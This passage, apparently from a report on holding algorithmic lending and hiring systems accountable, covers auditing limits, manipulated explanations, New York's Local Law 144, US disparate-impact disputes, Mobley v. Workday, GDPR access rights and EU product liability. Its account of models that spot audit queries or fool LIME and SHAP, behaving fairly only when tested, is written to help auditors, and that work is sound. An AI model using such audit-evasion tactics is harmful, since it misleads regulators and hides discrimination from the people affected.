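A provider that can recognise every query from an auditor can answer those queries as a fair model would and treat everyone else however it likes. Its answers to the auditor will be the same as an honest provider's, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two. The auditor needs other evidence, such as the scores that real applicants received.

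Researchers have made more progress on a milder case, in which the provider must stand by the answers it gave the auditor but may change everything else afterwards. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang, 2022) studies this case. An auditor who knows what kind of model the provider uses can choose questions whose answers allow few later changes. Suppose the model is a scorecard that starts from a set number of points and adds or subtracts fixed points for 30 yes-or-no inputs. The auditor asks for the score of an applicant with 30 "no" answers, and then for the scores of 30 more applicants, each with a single "yes" to a different input. Those 31 scores reveal the starting points and the value of every input, which together determine the scores of more than a billion possible applicants. If the provider later changes any other score, it has either contradicted one of the 31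 or stopped using a scorecard of that kind.

This advantage disappears with very flexible models. In *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (2024), Augustin Godinot and colleagues proved that if a model can fit any data at all, no strategy for choosing questions does better than random sampling at estimating the gap between groups. One applicant's score then puts no limit on another's, so earlier answers don't help the auditor choose later questions. Random sampling still works, but it requires a large sample. With approval rates near 60% and 45%, an auditor needs about 18,700 applicants from each group to estimate the gap to within 1 percentage point.

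Mixing in questions whose answers the auditor already knows helps a little. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Jade Garcia Bourrée and colleagues worked out when such questions catch a provider that changes its answers to look fair. They found that the known answers must not come from a public dataset, because the provider could then prepare for them.

The method is weaker for loans than for questions with definite answers, because nobody can predict perfectly who will repay. Suppose an auditor sends the applications of 1,000 past applicants, 500 from each group, whose repayment history it knows, and expects a good model to be right about 80% of them. If the provider turns 20 refusals in the disadvantaged group into approvals, that group's approval rate rises by 4 points and the model's measured accuracy falls by 2 points at most. The auditor would probably not notice the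 drop, because chance alone can move measured accuracy by 2.5 points in either direction.

A regulator that can combine the methods is in a much better position than these results suggest. It can send test applications that the provider has trouble recognising as tests, and compare their scores with those that banks received for real customers. If the two sets of scores are inconsistent, the provider needs to explain why.

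### Explanations that hide the real rule

A provider may also give a false explanation. For example, the refusal letter might blame a high card balance when the postcode caused the refusal. In a 2020 paper, Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan compared this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their looks but tells them they needed a tie. They proved that one person with one explanation cannot detect such a lie, because the provider can always invent a rule that fits that one case.

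Two applicants can sometimes detect a false explanation by comparing their cases. If a company says it refuses loans to anyone with a card balance above €4,000, and another applicant got a loan with a balance of €4,300, the explanation is false. But the company chooses which reasons to give, and an auditor may need many cases to find two that conflict. A vaguer explanation, such as "your card balance was among the factors", is almost impossible to disprove.

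Auditors can produce their own explanations, but a provider can manipulate those too. One popular tool, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's file, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Many of the copies are unrealistic, for example a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that detected such copies and applied a harmless rule to them, while using race or sex to decide real people's cases. In one test on German credit data, the model decided purely by sex, but LIME's explanations usually pointed to some innocent factor instead.

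*Fairwashing* (2019), by Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues, describes how a company can mislead people about its model without tampering with it. A complex model often has many simple approximations that match nearly all its decisions, and some look much fairer than others. The company searches for one that looks fair and presents it as a summary of how the model works. The summary may match the model's decisions for 95 applicants in 100 but not for the 5 whom the model treats unfairly.

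The best way to check an explanation is to test what it predicts. If the company tells the applicant that a card balance €2,000 lower would have produced a score of 621, a regulator can submit her file with that balance and check the score. A different score can show that the statement was false, but even a true statement may omit other factors that affected her score, such as her postcode.

### Turning legal duties into automatic checks

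Some duties are simple enough for a program to check without test applications. Piovano and colleagues designed such a system for the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. They chose transparency duties because a platform normally meets these by publishing something. Their cases include contact points, terms of service, transparency reports, the procedure for reporting illegal content, and the explanations platforms owe users about advertising and recommendations.

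The system collects a platform's web pages, analyses the text with language software and compares the result with rules written in deontic logic, a notation for duties, permissions and prohibitions. For example, Article 12 requires a contact point that users can reach electronically without having to rely solely on automated tools. A rule for it might look like this:

if the company offers an online service in the EU, then it is obligatory that (a contact point exists) and (users can choose a channel that is not fully automated)

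The program searches the site for an email address, form or telephone number, and then for signs of whether a person answers. Contact details are easy to find, but it is harder to tell whether a person answers, because the provider may promise a human reply and never send one.

A regulator could run such checks on thousands of companies every night. Piovano and colleagues think this would partly make up for regulators' smaller staffs, since a large platform may employ hundreds of engineers and lawyers on its content policies and a national regulator only a handful of technical experts. They intend the system to support officials, who would still make the decisions. For services with more than 45 million users in the EU, a warning from the program could lead the European Commission to demand access to databases and algorithms. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual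 turnover for a breach, and up to 1% for obstructing or misleading an investigation.

Piovano and colleagues acknowledge that a platform can meet its reporting duties without changing its harmful practices. The platform that filled in a compulsory field with the word "empty" would have passed a check that the field was not blank. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main factors behind their recommendations. A program can confirm that the statement exists, but somebody still has to test the recommendations to find out whether the statement is true.

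If a bank had to provide its refusal letters and decision records, a similar program could check whether every letter gives specific reasons and whether those reasons match the records.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, makes employers commission the tests themselves. It covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must test the software each year for bias by race and sex, and the employer must publish the results and tell candidates about the software. The auditor reports each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, the same ratio as in the loan example. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software.

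*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that, in the first months, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Consumer Reports' *New Research* counts 14 audit reports and 12 notices among a smaller set of 267 employers. In both counts, about one employer in twenty had published an audit.

Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law, uses no such software, or has decided that the law doesn't cover its software. Most of these employers may have done nothing wrong. The city's rules make it easy for an employer to decide that it is not covered, because they apply to a tool only if its output outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human decision. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several. The study's title refers to the resulting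 problem that investigators cannot count a missing report as a violation.

The published audits were also suspiciously good. Nearly all the ratios were above 0.8, although forthcoming research that the study cites suggests that many hiring tools fall below it. The likeliest explanation is that employers publish favourable audits and keep the others to themselves. A bad audit could bring a discrimination lawsuit, so, as Consumer Reports relates, the researchers thought that a company's lawyers might consider breaking Local Law 144 the safer course. (Whether a company can keep its own bias tests out of a lawsuit is a question of privilege.)

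Coverage had hardly improved a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 public reports covering 116 audits, which included only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

The state comptroller then examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The audit, published in December 2025, covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). They made 13 recommendations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that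 the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints.

The difference between 1 and 17 suggests that much of the failure came from the city not looking hard enough. But according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department also struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Candidates who do not know that software screened them have no reason to complain, so a regulator that relies on complaints will learn of very few cases.

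A better law would require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses such software. Failing to declare would then be a breach, which a program could detect overnight. An employer could still lie, but its false statement would be on record, whereas nobody can interpret an omission. The law could also require the software's provider to publish audits, because the provider can combine results from all its customers, while a single employer may have hired only 20 people from a group.

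### The dispute over unequal outcomes in the United States

A ratio of 0.75 helps a claimant only if the law attaches a consequence to it. Disparate-impact liability covers unequal outcomes without proof of intent, but the federal government has been removing it from its rules and enforcement since April 2025, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14281.

The fullest statement of its legal position is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026). The office, part of the Justice Department, advises the rest of the government on the law. Title VII is the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the opinion concerns hiring software and not loans. It concludes that the EEOC's 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of an employer's likely intent. It does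 not discuss the four-fifths ratio, which comes from those guidelines.

The office argues that almost every hiring requirement has an unequal effect on some group, so employers who fear liability will adjust their decisions by race, which is itself discrimination. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII. The office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the court read part of the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

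It would keep disparate impact as a way of exposing hidden intent, with three limits:

- The employer has to show only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job-related unless the claimant shows otherwise.
- The claimant must prove that one particular practice caused the gap.
- The claimant must identify an alternative that would produce a smaller gap and serve the employer equally well, including on cost.

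The first limit is a large change from the 1978 guidelines, under which an employer whose test had an adverse impact was expected to support it with a validation study. The guidelines list 19 to 34 essential items for documenting a study, depending on its type. The office regards this as far more than Title VII requires.

The office's argument is weakest on *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact. The lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate, but it still lost because neither its diploma requirement nor its intelligence test was significantly related to doing the job. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that disparate impact exists only to reveal intent. The office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had segregated its jobs by race. Congress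 also wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, using the words "business necessity". The office reads "necessity" to mean "convenient or helpful", which gives employers much more leeway than the word suggests.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She writes that the legal test for any screening tool should be whether it measures what the job requires. AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can explain, which is a strong argument for judging software by its results. A model trained on past hiring decisions may disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, so a search for intent would find none.

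Under the Office of Legal Counsel's approach, the results of an outside test would count for less. Suppose a screening tool passes 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another. An auditor who can query the tool on its own can show that the tool, not a later interview, causes the gap. But proving that another tool would work just as well usually requires the employer's data on staff performance, and often access to the model. The auditor's statistics would still have some use, because the office accepts them as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

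The opinion does not change the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private claims and claims under state law remain available. The office also did not address age discrimination, which a different statute covers. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent a repeal of its guidelines to the White House for review. The EEOC's published agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. According to National Law Review, the EEOC says the repeal would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

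For loans, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test, whose wording had been in Regulation B since 1977. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the new rule also states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. A second lawsuit against the rule began on 29 October 2026, when the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

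Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the lenders make much the same argument as the federal government, that the rule pushes them towards decisions based on race.

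Until the courts settle these cases, paired applications are safer evidence for an American borrower. If two files differ only in the applicant's sex and the scoring company gives them different scores, the claim is about different treatment, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids whether or not the effects test survives. A gap in approval rates may support a claim in New Jersey, but by itself it does not support one under the federal credit rule.

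## Obtaining the evidence from the provider

Outside tests can show that a system treats people differently, but most of the records that explain why belong to the provider or its customers. A claimant can ask the court to order the other side to hand over evidence, a process called disclosure, or discovery in the United States. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about hiring software in a federal court in San Francisco, shows how much a provider can withhold. The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

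### Suing the provider instead of the employers

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's screening software, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, and Workday replied that it was only a software vendor.

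The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) let most of the case continue. American laws against discrimination at work apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional part of hiring to it, such as rejecting candidates, whether a person or a program does the work.

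At the hearing she had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers who use the tool do not know it does this. They did not intend to discriminate, so if the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Many software companies would still not count as agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. By this test, the scoring company in the loan example seems closer to Workday, because it chooses the inputs and weights itself, although the statutes in *Mobley* cover jobs, not loans.

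Lin agreed with Workday that it is not an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for employers, and that Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that it meant to discriminate. Lin allowed his claims about unequal effects by race, age and disability to proceed. In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law Workday is responsible for its own conduct and not for its customers'.

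Under the spreadsheet test, the applicants have to show that Workday's AI, rather than a rule the employer chose, affected the result. For the age claim, they need to know whether the employer had turned the AI feature on for each application, how it rated the applicant, what the employer then did, and how old the applicant was. No single company is sure to have all of this information.

### Finding the people whom the software had rated

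In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Applicants can join only if they have applied since 24 September 2020 and Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them. People whom an employer screened out using only its own criteria cannot join. One Workday tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low.

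Workday objected that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period, and that its contracts barred it from looking at applicants' data. Lin thought these difficulties were manageable. Workday could see which customers had turned on AI features. It hosted the applicants' data, and its contracts let it look at confidential data under a court order. With a customer's consent, it could look up the rating that Candidate Skills Match had given an applicant. Where nobody had recorded an applicant's age, a graduation year could often be used instead.

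Workday then tried to exclude people rated by HiredScore, a company it had bought in 2024. HiredScore's tools rate applications (Spotlight) and suggest past applicants for new jobs (Fetch). Lin rejected this exclusion in July 2025 and told Workday to propose a timeline for identifying the customers that used the HiredScore tools, according to HR Dive. She later gave Workday until 10 September to list every employer that had enabled any of the three tools. The list went to an independent administrator, who would use it to check who could join. Lin accepted that releasing Workday's general customer list could be prejudicial, HR Dive reports.

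More than 15,000 people have since joined the age claim.

### What Workday did not have to hand over

In an order of 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the applicants Workday's own bias tests and its customers' applicant data, the two kinds of evidence they most wanted.

Workday had tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, and the applicants asked for the data, the code and the results. Workday claimed attorney-client privilege, which lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. Beeler agreed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood list her reasons in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*: Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the testing was for legal advice rather than business purposes, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator.

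The applicants cited *Upjohn* (1981), in which the Supreme Court held that privilege protects communications with a lawyer but not the facts communicated. Beeler preferred a 2004 decision from Georgia, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*. That decision separates raw data from a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it, because those choices can reveal the lawyer's thinking. Suppose the scoring company's lawyers pick 10,000 old loan applications, divide them by the applicant's age and compare the scores. On this reasoning, the applications are not privileged, but the selection, the analysis code and the results are.

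The applicants also argued that Workday had given up its privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public fact sheet. Beeler held that mentioning the tests was not enough to waive it. Lin upheld the decision on privilege in June, calling it "well-reasoned". Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, warns its clients that a company would probably lose the privilege if it used favourable results to defend itself in court.

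The request for customers' data failed because Beeler found that Workday did not control the data. An American court can order a party to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control", and control means a legal right to get the data on demand. Under Workday's standard contract, customers own their data and can go to court to stop a disclosure. Beeler held that the exception for court orders, which Lin had mentioned in 2025, did not amount to control.

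This is rather circular, because the contract lets Workday release the data if a court orders it to, but the court will not do so because the contract gives Workday no right to the data. The rule has a reason, though, since an order against Workday would force it to hand over property belonging to companies that had no chance to object. It is also good that Workday cannot freely read the files of all applicants to the 11,500 organisations that use its software.

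Lin sent back the question of whether Workday at least possessed the data, since they sit on its servers. Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the court decided in July 2026 that it did not. The data are in separate, password-protected customer accounts that Workday's contracts do not let it open freely.

The applicants obtained reports that Workday files with federal agencies about its own workforce. Workday hires with the same tools it sells, so these reports may show whether it knew of unequal results. They are a poor substitute for data about applicants, and the standard report counts employees by race and sex but not by age.

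### The gap between the provider and its customers

| Evidence | Who holds it | What the applicants can get |
|---|---|---|
| Which employers turned on the AI features | Workday | Workday had to give a list to an independent administrator |
| Bias tests of Candidate Skills Match | Workday and its lawyers | Nothing, because of privilege |
| Applicants' files, ratings and results | Each employer, in an account on Workday's servers | Nothing from Workday; they can ask each employer |
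| Workday's reports on its own workforce | Workday | The reports |

The applicants can still subpoena the employers, which means getting an order that requires them to provide evidence even though they are outside the lawsuit. Some employers responded that the applicants should get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to sort this out between them.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse the applicants' request for a class action and to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI rated the great majority of the 15,000 people who joined. It says the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the disclosed data do not include it. It also says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled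 one of the tools and from nearly 500 that had not.

The comparison between employers is weaker than it seems because people mostly join a lawsuit like this after employers have turned them down, so they will report rejections whether or not the software was on. A better test would compare older and younger applicants at employers with the software on and at employers with it off. Suppose that with it off, 25% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones get interviews, a ratio of 0.80, and that with it on, 24% and 12% do, a ratio of 0.50. That drop would be good evidence against the software, unless the employers that turned it on also differed in some other way. If the ratio stayed at 0.80, the software would probably not be the cause of the gap.

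To calculate those ratios, an expert needs ages and results from the employers and the settings from Workday. A sample of employers would be enough. The court could pick 20 employers with the tools on and 20 with them off, and ask them to let Workday export graduation years, ratings and results, without names, to a neutral expert. Beeler's ruling does not prevent this if the employers agree. If they refuse, the applicants would have to pursue 40 subpoenas instead of several hundred.

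Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, each applicant will have to pursue the claim alone, and few people could afford to obtain this evidence over one job.

The loan applicant would face the same problem on a smaller scale. The scoring company has the model, and the bank knows who got a loan and who later repaid. If the scoring company keeps its data in accounts that belong to the banks, it could make almost the same argument as Workday.

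### Whether bias tests should be privileged

The argument for privilege is that companies will test more honestly if the results cannot be used against them. Suppose an engineer suspects that a model marks down older applicants. If the results of any test would go to the opposing lawyers, the company is safest not testing, and the model stays as it is. With privilege, the company can find and fix the problem, which helps every later applicant. The employers in New York who apparently kept unfavourable audits to themselves show that this fear affects behaviour.

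One argument against privilege is that a company's own tests may be the only ones anyone has run on the full system with realistic data. The applicants objected that code is technical work by data scientists, and that putting a lawyer in charge of a data file should not make it legal advice. Favro, in *AI Governance*, calls it striking that the court treated the data as more than underlying facts. Privilege also doesn't oblige the company to fix anything. A company that found a large gap in 2024 and did nothing could keep that result secret as long as it didn't raise it in court.

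Beeler thought the tests were relevant but "not the best evidence" of unequal effects. She is probably right, because results for real applicants would be better evidence, but she also refused to make Workday produce those results. Either ruling would be easier to accept without the other, since applicants who can run their own analysis need the company's analysis much less.

The privilege covers Workday's tests and not the tool itself, so a reasonable compromise would protect the lawyers' choices and conclusions but let a neutral expert run a new test on the tool. For Candidate Skills Match, the expert could submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the graduation year, say 1995 and 2015.

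Compulsory audits also help, because a company will find it hard to claim that a test it ran to satisfy a regulator was for legal advice. Houston Harbaugh therefore advises companies to keep regulatory tests separate from those run for legal advice. This is sound advice for a defendant, but it would let a company find its weak points in private and then design the official audit to avoid them.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

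In Europe, the loan applicant could write to the company before suing. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask any company that controls their personal data for a copy of that data. If the company makes automated decisions about them, it must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company normally has a month to reply.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, the score counts as the automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, so the scoring company has to answer the letter itself. It can't send her back to the bank, the way some of Workday's customers tried to send the applicants to Workday.

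The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what a company must provide when a person asks it to explain an automated decision. The customer, CK, had asked why an automated credit check had led a phone company to refuse her a contract. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The score showed very good credit, although the phone company had refused her based on the firm's assessment. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the firm had not given her an adequate explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, decided that the firm had done enough, even though the firm had told her nothing more.

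CK went back to court. An expert whom the court appointed recommended that she receive:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth and address;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the firm gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced using the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

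The European court did not adopt this list. It held that a person is entitled to an explanation, in a form she can understand, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The firm also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the one it gave CK. The words "actually applied" help a claimant because a firm cannot satisfy them with a plausible account of some other calculation. But an ordinary person cannot tell whether the explanation is accurate, a problem the expert's longer list was meant to solve.

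The court dealt with that problem partly through its ruling on trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access where it would reveal a company's secrets, and the court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. That decision should not leave the person with nothing. In the loan case, a judge could read the whole scorecard and tell the applicant that the unpaid debt lowered her score by 40 points, while keeping the other weights secret. The company might even use a zero-knowledge proof to show the judge that one fact.

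This seems better than letting the company decide what to keep secret, but it depends on judges and officials who can understand a model or pay someone who can. It is also slow, and CK was still waiting for an explanation more than five years after the final ruling in her favour.

Her right covers only her own case, so it would not give her other applicants' scores, and without them she can't show whether one group does worse than another. The GDPR lets an authority demand all the information it needs, both from the company that controls the data and from any company that processes them on its behalf. A European Workday therefore could not refuse on the grounds that the data belong to its customers. If an authority chose to investigate, it could collect the model from one company and the results from another.

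### Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, used the same rights to find out how software managed them. With help from a British drivers' union, they sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. The district court granted only part of what they asked for in 2021, and the appeal court granted considerably more in April 2023.

Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic, so the closures counted as automated decisions and Uber had to explain them. Uber also had to explain how its software set fares and matched drivers with passengers. Ola had to explain how it used a score for the probability of fraud and a profile of each driver's earnings. Both companies wanted to keep such details secret,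 but the court held that secrecy could not justify denying the drivers a useful explanation.

The bank's employee who opened the applicant's file for 40 seconds would probably not impress that court either.

Uber did not provide the explanations immediately after losing. In October 2023 the district court found that it had still not complied in the case of two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties. Daily penalties are worth asking for, because without them a company will delay if it expects to lose more by explaining than by waiting.

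### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, when the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. This would matter to claimants such as the drivers, who wanted their data partly for disputes over pay and dismissal, and the loan applicant, who wants hers because she may sue. Under the present law, she does not have to give a reason. In 2023 the CJEU allowed a patient to get a free copy of dental records he wanted for a possible claim against the dentist. Under the proposal, a company could accuse the loan applicant of abuse and refuse her request, and she would have to challenge the refusal.

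The Commission also wants to reword Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lenders could then more easily justify refusing loans by software alone. People could still contest such decisions and ask for a human to review them.

Neither change had become law by mid-July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). A group of member states led by Germany and Poland had blocked a compromise text at the end of June, and the European Parliament was still preparing its position. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposes the proposals and thinks they would make it harder for people to challenge misuse of their data. It also reports that some of the governments behind the delay wanted the text to loosen the rules further, so the present rights could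 still be weakened.

### Settling access in the contract

The ruling on customers' data in *Mobley* depended mostly on the wording of a contract. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) points out that the wording protected the vendor but leaves employers open to subpoenas for the same data. It advises employers to negotiate for access to their applicants' data and scores, for the results of bias tests, and for a clear statement of what the vendor must do in a lawsuit. For the loan, such a contract might include these terms:

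| Subject | Possible wording | Dispute it would avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | The bank, its regulator or a court's expert may send test applications to the live model and inspect the model in confidence | Whether anyone outside the scoring company may test it |
| Log export | The scoring company sends the bank a complete decision record, in a form that software can read, within a day of each score | Which company has the record |
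| Retention | Both companies keep the records and every model version for as long as an applicant can sue, and longer if a dispute has begun | Whether the evidence still exists |
| Bias tests | The scoring company runs an agreed test each year and gives the bank the results | Whether all the tests are privileged |
| Court orders | Each company agrees in advance that the other may produce the records if a court asks | Whether one company can block disclosure by the other |

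The right to demand records is especially valuable in American courts. If the bank can obtain the scoring company's logs on demand, the courts treat the logs as within the bank's control and can order the bank to produce them. The applicant would benefit from the clause without being a party to the contract or suing the scoring company.

The log export puts another copy of her financial details at risk, but the bank already holds most of those details, and the companies can leave out any it does not need. Audit rights need limits. A provider with 500 customers could not reasonably host 500 separate inspections a year, but it could let the customers jointly appoint one auditor.

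Unfortunately, the bank and the scoring company may both prefer a contract that makes the evidence unobtainable. Favro draws the opposite lesson from *Mobley* and suggests that companies use their agreements to limit their control over customers' data, so that they have less to disclose. The bank may also want to have less to disclose, and a small bank that did want the scoring company's logs would have little power to make the company provide them.

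For these reasons the law should require some of the terms. EU financial regulation already comes close. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks' contracts for technology services that support critical or important functions to give the bank and its regulator rights of access, inspection and audit. The Act is meant to keep banks running through failures and cyberattacks, and whether it covers a particular scoring service is debatable. But where it does apply, the scoring company has already agreed to inspections by the regulator, which could ask for the decision records during one.

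## What courts do when records are missing or disputed

A right to inspect records is of little use once somebody has deleted them, and a court must then decide which side the missing records should count against. Providers would benefit from keeping as few records as possible if the claimant always bore the loss. But if the loss always fell on the provider, it could lose a case because a disk failed or because it deleted personal data as the law required. The European Union, the United States and England divide the risk of missing records differently.

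### Disclosure and presumed defects in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage their defective products cause, even if they were not careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so no court has applied it yet. Software counts as a product, and the preamble, in *On liability for defective products* (2024), adds that this includes software customers use over the internet and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

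The refused loan is a poor example here, because the directive covers injuries and damage to property or data. Suppose instead that a hospital's software sets a patient's dose of a blood thinner at 10 mg a day when it should be 5. She bleeds internally and sues the software company. Her claim would go like this:

1. She presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the prescription and a doctor's opinion that the dose was too high.
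2. Under Article 9, the court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, for example the log entry for her dose and the test reports for that version. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can restrict who sees trade secrets.
3. If the company does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the software was defective.
4. The court also presumes that a defect caused her injury if the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. Bleeding is typical of too much blood thinner.
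5. The company can rebut either presumption. The log might show that the software recommended 5 mg and a nurse typed 10.

According to the preamble, the court can order the company to compile new documents for the claimant from the evidence it holds, and Article 9 lets the court require a form that is easy to understand. The law firm CMS's *New evidence law in product liability* (2025) notes that independent experts have usually done this work in France, so a defendant there would now have to help prepare the case against itself. CMS also expects nervous companies to disclose far too much, which could overwhelm the claimant with technical files.

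Its other concern, which is harder to answer, is that a judge will have to distinguish a claimant who has no proof because there was no defect from one whose proof the company is withholding. A signed receipt like those issued by Beshane's software would help, because it proves that a record once existed. Without one, the judge may have to rely on the company's account.

A claimant can also obtain the presumption of a defect by showing that the software breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury she suffered. Under the preamble, this includes products that lack legally required means of logging their operation. She can also show an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. If the correct dose is 5 mg, a dose of 5,000 mg might qualify, but 10 mg probably would not.

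The presumption for technical complexity is likely to matter most for AI. It applies even if the company has disclosed everything. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult for the patient and she shows that they are likely. She must argue that proof would be excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove this or explain how the AI works. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty.

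The directive sets no numerical threshold for "likely". Suppose the expert evidence makes it 65% probable that a flaw in the model doubled her dose. In a country whose courts normally require near certainty, she would lose under the ordinary rule but could win under the directive. The company could still rebut the presumption, but it would need good records to do so.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product, unless the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that was still within its control. It may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence.

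Several companies may be liable for the same injury. If the dosing software relies on another firm's language model, and the model misread the patient's kidney test, she can sue both companies. Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so she can collect the full amount from either. If the court awards €200,000 and the software company is insolvent, the model's supplier owes her all of it. No contract between the companies can limit her rights, and their liability does not shrink because a nurse should have noticed the dose. A company that pays may be able to recover some of the money from the others.

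The directive does not regulate disclosure before a lawsuit or by third parties, so the patient may need national law to obtain the hospital's own records. Under its preamble, courts should also protect legally privileged material. A European company might therefore try, as Workday did, to withhold its lawyers' tests, though the presumption gives it a reason to disclose any other evidence it has.

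### Why the refused borrower cannot use the directive

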